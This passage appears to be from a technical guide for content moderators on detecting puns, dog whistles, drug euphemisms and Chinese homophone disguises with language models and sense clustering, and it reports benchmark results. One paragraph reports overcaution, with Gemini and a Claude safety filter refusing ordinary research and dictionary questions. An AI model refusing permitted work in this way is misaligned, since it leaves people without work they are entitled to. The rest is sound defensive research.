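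To test this, the researchers collected 100 puns and 100 ordinary sentences for each wording. One pair was "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" and "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic". All seven models they tested had precision about 15 to 21 percentage points lower than on the 2017 data. GPT-4o's precision fell from about 98% to 80%. DeepSeek-R1 found 98% of the puns, but only about 70% of the sentences it labeled as puns were puns.

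Zangari and Marcuzzo also took 200 puns and replaced the pun word with something that ruined the joke. For example, they changed the last word of "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" (a pun on "drag on") to "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the versions with a similar-sounding replacement, such as "brag gone". Its best result was 59%, for synonyms of the target word, such as "prolong".

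The researchers suspect that the models were repairing the jokes. This would be partly useful in a detector, because someone who writes "brag gone" where "drag on" would fit may well be disguising the phrase and expecting readers to recover it. But the models also identified puns that the text did not support. In 66 of the 80 wrong GPT-4o answers that annotators examined, the model had proposed a meaning that the context did not support. A filter that made the same mistake would find hidden meanings in innocent posts.

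### Finding the second meaning

PunGraph, the system by Su, Huang and colleagues that lists similar-sounding words for heterographic puns, also handles homographic puns. For these, it gives the language model a list of the pun word's WordNet definitions to choose from. The researchers tested it on the 1,298 homographic puns that the organisers used for interpretation in 2017.

| Model | At least one meaning right | Both meanings right | Both right with PunGraph |
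|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.8% | 34.7% | 45.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.8% | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 97.6% | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 76.3% | Not tested |

The models nearly always found one meaning but often missed the other. If the missed meaning is the one that breaks the rule, the filter will misjudge the post. These percentages cannot be compared with the 2017 scores, because Su, Huang and colleagues accepted any explanation close enough to the right one, while the 2017 systems had to choose an exact WordNet sense. The gains from PunGraph are also somewhat inflated because, as with heterographic puns, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to apply it.

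With PunGraph, 91.5% of Qwen-2.5-7B's remaining errors on homographic puns came from choosing a wrong definition from the list, and only 5.9% came from the right definition being missing. But the organisers of the 2017 competition had already removed the 19% of homographic puns whose meanings were not both in WordNet, so missing definitions would cause more errors in ordinary posts.

### The effect of the question

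An operator's wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. *I See What You Did There* tested this with 445 picture-and-caption puns and 890 similar picture-caption pairs without a pun. In one pun, two pears hold hands above the words "We make a great pear". The non-pun version replaces the pears with apples and changes the caption to match.

The researchers asked each question in two forms, one worded to favour the answer "pun" and the other "not a pun". The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did on homophonic puns, in which the two words sound exactly alike.

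| What the prompt asked | Puns found | Non-puns correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a pun | 93.3% | 37.9% |
| Whether it is not a pun | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| Whether it is a pun, with an explanation | 79.4% | 91.0% |
| The same, with a check of each step | 84.0% | 91.5% |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.1 labeled most non-puns as puns. Because there were twice as many non-puns as puns, only about 43% of the items it labeled as puns were real puns. That share rose to about 82% when the model also had to name the two words and explain both meanings, but it missed more puns. For homographic puns, the share of non-puns it correctly identified rose from 24.3% with the first prompt to 87.8% when it had to explain.

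The last row shows the results of a more detailed prompt, which instructed the model to describe what was actually in the picture, copy the pun word exactly from the caption, and then check that the two were linked in sound or meaning. With this prompt, the model identified more puns than when it was simply asked for an explanation, and it correctly rejected about as many non-puns.

An operator who asks only "Does this post contain a hidden meaning?" may therefore get far too many positive answers. It would be better to ask the model to name the word, state both meanings and quote the part of the post that supports each one. GPT-5.1 is no longer one of the newest models, so operators should repeat the comparison with the model their filter uses.

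### Dog whistles

A dog whistle also has two meanings, an ordinary one that most readers see and a coded one that only a particular group recognises. "Soy", for instance, usually refers to a food, but some people online use it to mock liberal men as weak. Unlike someone making a typical pun, the writer of a dog whistle usually wants to be able to deny the second meaning.

Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, treated the problem as word sense disambiguation. They searched Reddit comments and US congressional speeches for terms from a published glossary of 340 dog whistles and their coded meanings. They found about 7 million passages, which were not labelled to show where a term had its coded meaning.

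To separate coded uses of a term from ordinary ones, the researchers gave a language model a definition of "dog whistle", a term from the glossary with its coded meaning, and ten sentences containing the term. They asked it to identify the sentences that used the coded meaning. Because its answers varied, they repeated the question up to five times and kept only the answers that stayed the same.

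They first tried this on 124 passages, covering 13 terms, that two team members had labelled by hand. GPT-4 did best, with a precision of up to 96.2% when its answers had to agree. Recall was lower because the researchers discarded any coded passage on which the model gave inconsistent answers. That helped them build a clean collection of examples, but a filter that worked this way would miss more abuse.

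Kruk and colleagues then ran GPT-4 three times on each of 100,000 passages and kept 16,550 as coded uses. These make up the Silent Signals dataset, which covers 298 dog whistles and takes about 80% of its examples from Reddit. Most of the passages they discarded were probably ordinary uses, and a filter that blocked every listed term would have blocked those too.

When the researchers checked 400 of the examples by hand, precision was 85.3%, well below the figure from the small test. It rose to 89.4% when they also counted as correct any term whose coded meaning differed from the one in the glossary. Most of the remaining errors were passages where the speaker referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it. In one, a member of Congress used the word "terrorist" while warning that the fight against terrorism might turn into a war against Islam. GPT-4 had identified the meaning but not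 the speaker's purpose, and a filter that made the same mistake could punish people for criticising prejudice.

The task is easier when the prompt supplies the coded meaning. In a separate test, the researchers gave models 100 sentences and only a general definition of a dog whistle. GPT-4 judged correctly 85% of the time whether a sentence contained one, but identified the term in only 60% of cases and its meaning in 55%. Adding examples to the prompt raised the last two figures to 71% and 67%. Crowd workers did worse than GPT-4 at all three steps. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, reports that the glossary's creators had seen a similar effect, with a model explaining covert meanings better when the prompt defined the concept of a dog whistle.

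Some models refused to answer. Google's Gemini blocked some passages containing words such as "terrorists", even after the researchers had turned down its adjustable safety settings. Newer models still do this. In the tests by Philippov and colleagues, the safety filter on Claude Fable 5 declined 297 of 4,861 ordinary dictionary questions, nearly all of them from two documents. A moderation system should send unanswered questions to another model or to a person, because a missing answer is not evidence that a post is harmless.

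### Meanings missing from the list

All of these methods can choose only a meaning that somebody has already listed. The glossary that Kruk and colleagues used gives "terrorist" one coded meaning, directed at Muslims, but they found people on Reddit using the word for liberals who support LGBTQ rights. GPT-4 had flagged these comments as coded but could give the word only the glossary's meaning, so a moderator who relied on it would have misunderstood whom the comments were attacking.

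An operator can add a sense to the list as soon as they learn of it. For example, a standard dictionary won't list "porn" as a meaning of "corn", but one extra line in the prompt lets a language model include that meaning among its options. A bi-encoder can also take a new definition, although it may handle it less well if its training data contained nothing similar.

It also helps to let the detector reject every listed sense. The lexicographers who worked for Philippov and colleagues could say that none of the senses fitted, but the language models had to choose one. Given that option, a model might detect that "music festival" does not have its usual meaning in a post about tear gas and arrests. If the list didn't include "protest", the detector would have to work out that meaning by comparing the post with others that use the same phrase.

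## Grouping the uses of a word to find meanings no list contains

Posts that use "music festival" to mean a protest probably mention police and arrests, while posts about real festivals mention bands and tickets. A program that collected many posts with the phrase could separate the two kinds without knowing either meaning in advance. Researchers call this sense clustering, or word sense induction.

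### Sorting six uses of "corn"

Sense clustering usually has five steps:

1. Collect many texts that contain the word.
2. Use a language model such as BERT to compute a contextual vector for each use.
3. Group the vectors that lie close together.
4. Choose the number of groups.
5. Have a person or a language model read each group and name its meaning.

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers. The invented ones below have only two, which roughly show how much the surrounding words relate to food and how much they relate to adult content.

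| Use | Vector |
|---|---|
| "Boil the corn for five minutes" | (9, 1) |
| "We planted corn behind the barn" | (8, 2) |
| "Corn goes well with butter" | (7, 0) |
| "He spends all night watching corn" | (1, 8) |
| "Corn sites should check users' ages" | (2, 9) |
| "She used to be a corn star" | (3, 7) |

A common grouping method, k-means, starts with two of the uses as centres and groups every other use with the nearer centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

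Suppose the program starts with the "boil" and "butter" sentences, which are both about food. In the first round, only the "barn" sentence joins "boil", and the other three join "butter". The averages are then (8.5, 1.5) and (3.25, 6). "Butter" is now much closer to the first centre, so it changes groups, and the second round separates the two meanings. The final centres are

food: ((9 + 8 + 7) / 3, (1 + 2 + 0) / 3) = (8, 1)

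porn: ((1 + 2 + 3) / 3, (8 + 9 + 7) / 3) = (2, 8)

A seventh post reads "My phone blocks corn sites" and has the vector (3, 6). Its distances from the centres are

to food: √((3 − 8)² + (6 − 1)²) = √50 ≈ 7.1

to porn: √((3 − 2)² + (6 − 8)²) = √5 ≈ 2.2

The program therefore puts it in the second group.

### Choosing the number of groups

In this example the operator asked for two groups, but usually nobody knows how many meanings a word has. One solution is to try several numbers and compare their silhouette scores. For each use, let a be its average distance from the rest of its own group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The score is

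(b − a) / max(a, b)

For "Boil the corn", a is about 1.8 and b is about 9.9, so the score is 0.82. A score near 1 means the use fits its group well, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The program keeps the number of groups that gives the highest average score.

The silhouette score can't show that a word has only one meaning, because calculating it requires the average distance from each use to the uses in the nearest other group, so there must be at least two groups.

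### Naming the groups

A moderator or a language model can name a group by reading the uses closest to its centre. *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (2025) gave models several uses of a word in a new sense, one missing from an older dictionary, and had them write a definition.

Some groups will cover only part of a larger meaning and should not get their own name, so the person or model naming the groups also needs to be able to merge them.

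### A simple rule that is hard to beat

*In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) argues that earlier tests were unrealistic because they consisted mostly of words with several meanings. A system working through ordinary text also has to discover which words have more than one meaning. The paper therefore tests words drawn at random from a labelled collection of English texts, including many words with a single meaning.

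Their main measure, B-cubed F, is based on precision and recall for each use. Precision is the share of the use's group that has the same meaning, and recall is the share of all uses with that meaning that are in the group. B-cubed F averages each over all uses, then combines the two averages as F1 does.

Putting all uses of a word in one group scored 74.4 out of 100 on the final test, while the best method that worked from unlabelled text alone scored 74.0. A version that also used Wiktionary, the volunteer-written online dictionary, scored 76.0. It used Wiktionary to train the vectors, supply example sentences and set the number of groups.

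Mosolova and colleagues also asked language models to sort all the uses of a word by meaning. In these earlier tests, GPT-4o scored 66.9 and the one-group rule scored 73.6. Two Llama models could no longer follow the task after about 300 sentences. All three models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better.

But the one-group rule is useless to a moderator. If 95 of 100 uses of "corn" mean the food and 5 mean porn, putting every use in one group gives a recall of 1 and a precision of (95 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.905. The resulting score is about 0.95, even though the system missed every disguised use. A better test for an operator is whether the rare meaning gets its own group.

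### Masking a word and filling the gap

A related method hides a word and asks a language model what could fill the gap. Wanzheng Zhu and colleagues introduced a version for moderators in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*. It starts from a list of plain target words, such as "marijuana", and looks for other words that people use in their place:

1. Train BERT further on posts from the forum, so that it learns how people write there.
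2. Find sentences that contain a target word, and hide that word.
3. Discard sentences that reveal too little, such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?" A sentence stays only if a target word is among BERT's five best guesses for the gap.
4. For every word in BERT's vocabulary, add up its probabilities across the remaining gaps, and rank the words by their totals.

"Pot" would rank high because it fits many of the gaps that "marijuana" left.

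A second program then identifies what each euphemism means. For "weed", it hides the word wherever it appears, discards sentences that don't seem to be about drugs, and predicts which target word belongs in each remaining sentence. It chooses the target word it predicted most often. The program needs no hand-labeled examples because it learns from sentences in which it has hidden a known target word.

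Zhu and colleagues tested both programs on posts from Reddit about drugs, posts from the social network Gab about sex, and posts from several sources about weapons.

| Subject | Posts | Correct among first 10 suggestions | Correct among first 100 | Right target word ranked first | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1,271,907 | 50% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Weapons | 310,898 | 40% | 20% | 33% | 11% |
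| Sex | 2,894,869 | 70% | 19% | 32% | 8% |

Discarding uninformative sentences mattered a lot. Without that step, only 30% of the first ten drug suggestions were correct. The detection scores probably understate accuracy somewhat, because a real euphemism was marked wrong if it was missing from the reference list. When the researchers examined ten of the supposed mistakes about drugs, they found that five were real euphemisms. Identifying the word a euphemism stands for is much less reliable. For drugs, the right word was among the first three answers only 38% of the time, so a moderator would have to check each answer.

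The method did much worse in a preliminary test on racial slurs. The researchers suggest this is because people use slurs loosely and in place of general swearwords, whereas "pot" nearly always refers to one drug.

### Judging each use instead of each word

A filter can't use a list containing "pot" to tell which posts are about cooking. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with JEDIS, which classifies each use of a word separately. JEDIS masks 46 unambiguous drug names in forum posts and learns what the surrounding text looks like, using other masked nouns as contrasting examples.

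Context alone is sometimes not enough, since "Oh boy do I love ___" could end with a drug or with "Fridays". A second part of JEDIS therefore uses the word's own vector, but this part has little weight because the system would otherwise mostly memorise the 46 names.

The researchers tested JEDIS on 1,000 Reddit sentences that contained none of those names.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
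| Word list made with Zhu's method | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructed | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| JEDIS | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Part of the older method's low recall comes from BERT's vocabulary. The method can suggest only words that BERT stores as one piece, so it could never suggest "valium". It also wrongly suggested "met", apparently because BERT splits "meth" into "met" and "h".

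JEDIS still depends on its starting list. When the list had 23 names instead of 46, recall fell to 0.34. JEDIS also often flagged alcohol and caffeine, which people discuss in much the same way as illegal drugs.

Song and colleagues also tried training JEDIS only on sentences that passed Zhu's test for informative contexts. Precision rose to 0.79, but recall fell to 0.28. Recall stayed at 0.62 when they trained it on an equally small random sample. Training only on obvious cases apparently makes a detector miss subtler ones.

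### Finding new dog whistles

Dog whistles are harder to discover than drug slang. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, gave programs a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and asked them to find the rest. Their own system, EarShot, has three steps:

1. Turn every post into a vector.
2. For each post with a known dog whistle, find the post with the most similar vector.
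3. Extract possible dog whistles from these similar posts.

One version of the third step prompts a language model to list the dog whistles. Another version, which takes less compute, keeps only the posts that a classifier or language model flags, then runs ordinary keyword software on them.

The table shows each method's best F0.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. F0.5 is like F1 but gives more weight to precision, which matters here because a person has to review every suggestion.

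| Collection | Similar word vectors | Masked words | EarShot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit: 16,000 posts, each with a dog whistle | 5.9 | 1.1 | 23.3 |
| Gab: about 300,000 posts | 1.9 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Twitter: 7 million posts | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

The masked-word method, adapted from Zhu's, did worst partly because it can suggest only single tokens from its model's vocabulary, while many dog whistles are phrases. EarShot's best score on Twitter came from a very cautious version, which found only about two of roughly 140 terms. A version that asked a language model directly found 60% of them, but more than 99% of its suggestions were wrong.

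Real conditions would be harder still, because Sasse and colleagues made sure that a million of the 7 million tweets contained a known term, although they did not check whether each use was coded. On the other hand, they counted a real dog whistle as a mistake if it was missing from their glossary, and their language models were small and are now old.

All the systems missed emojis and phrases with common innocent uses, such as "Federal Reserve". They also tended to miss recent terms, the ones moderators most need help with. Besides context, detectors can use social and temporal patterns in online conversations, as a 2024 method described in *IYKYK* does to find extremist vocabulary.

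### Words that have gained an offensive meaning

Some words gain an offensive meaning and keep the old one. "Snowflake" still refers to the weather but is also a political insult. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) built a list of such words from dictionary definitions. The table shows how they narrowed the list.

| Step | Words left |
|---|---|
| Combine nine lists of offensive words | 21,263 |
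| Keep basic forms that have at least four letters and a usable Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Require an offensive and a neutral sense, and uses in both old and modern texts | 2,503 |
| Ask a language model about the definitions | 522 |
| Ask two larger models whether the word was offensive in each period | 23 |
| Check by hand | 19 |

The old texts were American newspapers from 1770 to 1964, and the modern ones were roughly 50 million online posts from 2001 to 2024.

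In the fourth step, a small model, Qwen3-4B, received a word's definitions but not the word itself, so that it could not rely on the word's modern reputation. It had to classify whether the word had at least one offensive meaning and one inoffensive one. The first version of the prompt included two worked examples and quotations showing how people had used the words, and it removed only 3% of the candidates. A version with just the definitions removed 79%.

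The researchers blame the quotations, which seemed to influence the model more than the definitions did. But they removed the worked examples at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible. The weak filter's answers may also have been correct. The previous step had kept only words with both an offensive and a neutral sense in Wiktionary, so nearly every word should have passed. The stricter version kept five known examples, including "snowflake", but that is too few to show how many suitable words it lost.

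For the fifth step, Franzese and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash judge each word twice, once as a linguist from the early 20th century and once as a modern one. A word became a candidate if the two judgments differed. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their candidates, and runs of different models shared about 5%. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times, combined its candidates, and kept the 23 words that both models had proposed.

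HALTT can't find a hidden meaning that Wiktionary doesn't record. It is more useful for testing a filter, for example to check whether it wrongly blocks weather reports about snowflakes. All 19 words became more offensive over time, which the researchers attribute to their sources, since newspapers rarely printed slurs and the modern posts came largely from extremist forums.

### A new code word with few uses

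Sense clustering needs enough uses to form a group, and hidden meanings can be very rare. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) found that only 28 of 5,895 tweets containing "smack" referred to heroin or other opioids. A clustering program could easily merge so few uses into a larger group.

Extra text generally helps. Mosolova and colleagues raised one method's score from 71.1 to 73.6 by adding up to 150 textbook sentences for each word. Such text would probably not help with a code word like "corn", because the textbook sentences would all belong to the food group. A better grouping method might help. *Graph-based Clustering for Detecting Semantic Change Across Time and Languages* (2024) reports that its groups captured even rare meanings.

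*Solving Word-Sense Disambiguation and Word-Sense Induction with Dictionary Examples* (2025) instead compares a new use of a word with example sentences for each known meaning. If none is a reliable match, the use becomes a candidate for a new meaning. This method doesn't group uses, so it can work with a single post.

Carpenter and colleagues also tested detectors on words with no history as code words. They replaced the slang in 80 tweets about opioids, and the same words in 80 other tweets, with the names of Pokémon. They then asked four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tweets referred to opioids. Average precision was 0.98 and average recall 0.59. The models could often identify the subject from the rest of the tweet, although the test did not ask them to name the drug. If a new code word appeared in three such tweets, a model with that recall would flag at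 least one about 93% of the time, assuming its mistakes were independent. A moderator could then search for other uses of the word.

Euphemisms that writers invent for one occasion seem to be harder for older methods to detect. In *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report a 76-fold improvement over the previous best detector. A ratio that large mainly shows the earlier detector found almost none of these euphemisms.

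### Groups that reflect topic instead of meaning

Contextual vectors reflect a text's topic as well as the word's meaning. *Deriving Word Vectors from Contextualized Language Models using Topic-Aware Mention Selection* (2021) sorted each word's uses by topic and computed a vector for each topic. "Sky" had different vectors for mythology, landscapes and geology, even though its meaning was the same.

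Zhu and colleagues used k-means on moderation data to divide sentences containing a euphemism into two groups, hoping to separate those about drugs from the rest. Some of the groupings instead separated good drugs from bad ones, or pleasant experiences from unpleasant ones. Grouping therefore hardly changed how often the program identified the right drug (6% with grouping, 7% without). They represented each sentence by averaging fixed word vectors, so contextual vectors might do better.

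If the food meaning of "corn" split into recipes and farming, a moderator could merge the two groups. A group that mixed the food and porn meanings would be worse. Grouping depends on context, so in a hypothetical case, posts about cooking videos might end up with posts about porn because both mention watching and subscribing. A filter that blocked the group would then block the cooking videos too.

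### A pun that belongs to two groups

Suppose a farmer jokes, "They flagged my channel for too much corn". The farmer intends both meanings, and the post might have the vector (5, 5). It is 5.0 from the food centre and 4.2 from the porn centre, so k-means groups it with porn and loses the food meaning.

A program could instead give each use a share in every group. If the shares are inversely proportional to distance, the joke is 46% food and 54% porn, while "My phone blocks corn sites" is 24% food and 76% porn. Entrants in a 2013 sense-clustering competition were asked for such graded answers. In their newer test, Mosolova and colleagues kept only the first meaning when a use had several, so their scores don't measure performance on double meanings.

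The closest measured case to puns involves a word with related meanings. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) describes a program that grouped uses of "newspaper". The program clearly separated uses that meant the company from uses that meant the physical object, but it divided uses that meant the newspaper's content between those two groups. Puns would probably cause the same problem, but this is an inference.

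### A meaning that changes after the groups are made

A program that always chooses the nearest centre will assign every new use to an old group, even if the word has gained a new meaning. If people began to use "corn" for bad jokes, and one such post had the vector (0, 0), the program would label it "food" because it would be 8.1 from the food centre and 8.2 from the porn centre.

As a simple precaution, the program can set aside any use that is too far from every centre. All six original uses are within 1.5 of their centres, so a limit of 3 would accept the post about the phone and set aside the post about bad jokes. It would also set aside the farmer's pun, so somebody would still have to find out why a use did not fit. Once there were enough similar uses, the program could run the grouping again.

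This failure of old groups follows from how the method works, but the evidence that detectors get worse with age comes from trained classifiers. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which hate speech models' F1 fell by more than 10–15% on posts from a different period than their training data.

Watching for sudden changes in a word's vectors can cause false alarms. *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection* (2022) found bursts of apparent change when a word's contexts had shifted but its dictionary meaning had not. For example, a crop failure could shift the contexts of "corn" by filling the news with stories about prices.

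Coded meanings can also disappear. If people stopped calling protests "music festivals", a detector that kept the old group might flag posts about a real festival where police made arrests. An operator could reduce this risk by giving recent uses more weight and removing groups that no longer gain new posts.

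## Asking a language model to read disguised text

Matching sounds, choosing between listed senses and clustering each work on some kinds of disguise and miss others. A general-purpose language model is trained on a lot of slang, wordplay and misspelled text, so an operator could instead give it the whole post and ask whether the post breaks a rule.

The operator still has to decide how to ask. Researchers have compared five main options:

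- a plain question that asks only for a verdict
- step-by-step reasoning, in which the model writes out its reasons before its verdict
- added pronunciation, such as pinyin next to the Chinese characters
- added context, such as the sentence around a suspicious word
- examples of disguised words and what they stand for

Most of this research is on Chinese, where dozens of characters can share one syllable. C2TU, which uses a word list and a homophone graph, correctly restored far more Chinese sentences than GPT-4o did when given only instructions.

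### Sentences disguised by software

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large tests. They took about 4,600 sentences from Chinese websites, half of them offensive, and used software to replace every swearword on a list with a homophone. The software also replaced 30% of the characters in each sentence at random, to imitate typing errors. For the harmless half, they favoured sentences that also contained a listed swearword, so a model could not succeed just by spotting those words.

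They scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 for offensive sentences and the F1 for harmless ones. Random guessing would score about 0.50. GPT-4o scored 0.796 on the original sentences and 0.638 on the disguised ones when instructed in Chinese, and 0.764 and 0.677 when instructed in English. Chinese instructions worked better than English ones on the originals but worse on the disguised versions. Three smaller models, which the researchers had trained on other offensive Chinese posts, scored between 0.677 and 0.700 on the originals and between 0.547 and 0.650 on the disguised versions.

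GPT-4o sometimes gave the correct verdict without understanding the sentence. In one example, the writer had reported somebody and then mocked them. The character 家 ("home", jiā) stood for "and", and the next character, 爆 (bào), began the verb. GPT-4o read the two together as "domestic violence", which has the same pronunciation. It still called the sentence offensive because it recognised a later insult.

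The software took its homophones from a dictionary, whereas real users prefer looser substitutions and also mix characters with letters and digits.

### Real comments from RedNote

*Lost in Pronunciation* tests models on disguises that people actually wrote. Its benchmark, PCR-ToxiCN, has 500 comments from RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social network. Every comment contains a substitution based on sound, but only 250 are offensive. In the other 250, the substitutions are wordplay or typing errors. Three native speakers labelled the comments, and the researchers left out any that were unclear without context.

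The researchers gave each model a definition of offensive language, warned it that the text might contain homophones, and asked it to reply with only a 1 or a 0. They also tried a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning first, and another that added the comment's pinyin without tone marks. The table shows the results for three of the seven models. o3-mini has only one row because OpenAI had already trained it to reason before answering.

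| Model and request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain question | 0.948 | 0.436 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.939 | 0.372 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o, with pinyin | 0.933 | 0.500 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, plain question | 0.780 | 0.524 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 0.835 | 0.404 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with pinyin | 0.788 | 0.580 | 0.668 |
| o3-mini | 0.877 | 0.544 | 0.672 |

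Most of the models' errors were offensive comments they failed to flag. When asked the plain question, GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged 6 of the 250 harmless ones. As with the coded restaurant reviews, precision would be lower on ordinary traffic.

The best F1 score, o3-mini's 0.672, understates how well the model did. Flagging all 500 comments would score almost the same, 0.667, but o3-mini judged 73.4% of the comments correctly and wrongly flagged only 19 harmless ones. F1 is misleading when so many of the test items are positive, as in the 2017 pun competition.

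The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of disguise. PCR-ToxiCN has four classes, and the table gives a harmless example of each. It also shows F1 scores for a filter that flags everything and for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that scored almost the same as o3-mini overall.

| What replaces the character | Example | Comments | Offensive | QwQ-32B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
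| Other characters | "Miss Li" (李姐, lǐ jiě) for "understand" (理解, lǐjiě) | 352 | 48% | 0.593 | 0.649 |
| Letters | "eye" for "love" (爱, ài) | 87 | 57% | 0.842 | 0.730 |
| Numerals | "88" for "bye-bye" | 32 | 41% | 0.815 | 0.578 |
| A mixture | "1 chicken meeting" (1个鸡会) for "a chance" (一个机会) | 29 | 62% | 0.710 | 0.766 |

All the models with published scores by class did worst on character replacements. This is probably because a replacement character has its own meaning, while letters stand out in a Chinese sentence and often form a well-known abbreviation. The numeral and mixed classes are too small for close comparisons, such as between Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 0.875 on the mixed comments, and QwQ-32B, which scored much lower.

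The researchers also found that models scored higher on near-homophones than on exact ones. Qwen2.5-72B's F1 was 0.710 for near-homophones and 0.485 for exact homophones, but this gap is not evidence that near-homophones are easier to read. 57% of the comments with near-homophones were offensive, compared with 30% of those with exact homophones, so flagging every comment would produce almost the same gap, with F1 scores of 0.726 and 0.462.

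### "This building is sheltered from the wind"

One comment reads 这大厦避风了 ("This building is sheltered from the wind"), but the writer meant "This idiot has gone crazy". In toneless pinyin, the part after 这 ("this") is *da sha bi feng le*. Read literally, *da sha* means "building" and *bi feng* means "shelter from the wind", but in the insult *da sha bi* is a vulgar term for "big idiot" and *feng* means "crazy".

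When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o classified the comment as harmless. Its reasoning was that the sentence was an ordinary description with no personal attack, vulgar language or offensive meaning formed by homophones. Qwen2.5-32B's output likewise explained that a building can provide shelter from the wind.

Both models had reasoned only about the literal meaning. The request was to analyse the comment step by step, and it included no instruction to read the comment aloud or try other ways of dividing the syllables. As with "fried chicken" in the coded restaurant reviews, the literal reading made sense, so nothing prompted the models to look for another.

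Step-by-step reasoning lowered the F1 score of all five models tested with it and generally made them more cautious about flagging comments. With it, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 15 harmless comments instead of 38, but missed 132 offensive ones instead of 104. A model that has to justify its verdict may flag only what it can support from the visible words. GPT-5.1 showed the same trade-off on puns when it had to explain its answers.

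Reasoning can help models a great deal when they use it to work through the pronunciation. Yue and colleagues gave models nonsense strings such as 仁截帝聆 (rén jié dì líng) and asked which four-character idiom had the same pronunciation. The answer here is 人杰地灵, which praises a place and its people. Qwen3-8B, a small model that can run with or without a reasoning stage, got 15.2% right without reasoning and 56.3% with it. The gap is large, though the figures are not exactly comparable because the model was tested on all 1,098 strings without reasoning but only 300 with it. On a related task, comparing how similar words sound, the model's written reasoning often began by converting the characters to pinyin.

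### Memory or reasoning from sound

A model can recover the word behind a popular disguise without using sound, because its training data contain explanations of the disguise. It may then fail on a new disguise of the same word. To measure how much models rely on memorization, Ma, Feng and colleagues built HomoP-CN, a benchmark of 365 homophones from the Chinese social networks Weibo and Tieba, with four new variants of each.

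One familiar disguise is "banana green" (蕉绿, jiāo lǜ) for "anxiety" (焦虑, jiāolǜ). The table shows its variants. For each kind of variant, it also gives the share of all words that three models restored when they saw the variant without a surrounding sentence.

| Form | Example | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar disguise | 蕉绿 (jiāo lǜ) | 83.3% | 62.2% | 21.6% |
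| One new character, same sound | 蕉律 (jiāo lǜ) | 63.6% | 42.2% | 9.9% |
| All new characters, same sound | 浇律 (jiāo lǜ) | 51.5% | 33.7% | 6.0% |
| One new character, different tone | 绞绿 (jiǎo lǜ) | 53.7% | 38.6% | 8.2% |
| All new characters, different tones | 搅侣 (jiǎo lǚ) | 37.0% | 34.5% | 1.9% |
| Average of the four variants | | 51.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |

A fourth model, Llama 3.1-8B, restored only 5.2% of the familiar disguises and 2.2% of the variants.

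The variants in the second and third rows are pronounced exactly like the familiar disguise, yet DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points when all the characters were new. A reader who worked only from sound would have restored all three forms equally often.

Ma, Feng and colleagues summarise this effect with a consistency ratio. They take only the familiar disguises that a model restored, work out the share of each one's four variants that the model also restored, and average those shares:

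consistency ratio = (1/N) × Σ (variants restored / 4)

N is the number of familiar disguises the model restores. Suppose it restores three, and then restores all four variants of the first, two of four variants of the second and none of the third. Its ratio is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. The ratio would be close to 0 for a model that had only memorised pairs of words and close to 1 for one that worked reliably from sound.

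The accuracy figures set an upper limit on each model's ratio. If every variant that DeepSeek-R1 restored came from a familiar disguise it also restored, its ratio would be 51.4 / 83.3, or about 0.62. If some came from disguises it failed to restore, the ratio would be lower. The same calculation gives limits of 0.60 for o3-mini and 0.30 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B therefore depended much more on having seen the disguise before, but even DeepSeek-R1 failed to restore at least 38% of the variants of words it had recognised.

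Models were less consistent when the familiar disguise had its own meaning, sounded less like the target word, or had fewer characters than the target word. The target word's frequency made little difference, although the researchers had expected models to rely more on memory for common words.

A low ratio can have causes other than memory. Some familiar disguises keep one character of the target word, so a variant that replaces that character removes a visual clue as well as the familiar spelling. Changing the tones also makes the word harder to recover by sound. Without a sentence for context, even a person might not connect 搅侣 with "anxiety", and one model in the researchers' illustration answered "make friends" (交友, jiāoyǒu).

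A model that has memorized common disguises is useful in a filter as long as the disguises stay the same. An operator who tests the model only on well-known disguises will overestimate how well it handles new ones. The operator can check this with new variants, which a program can easily generate from a table of characters and their pinyin.

### Adding context and examples

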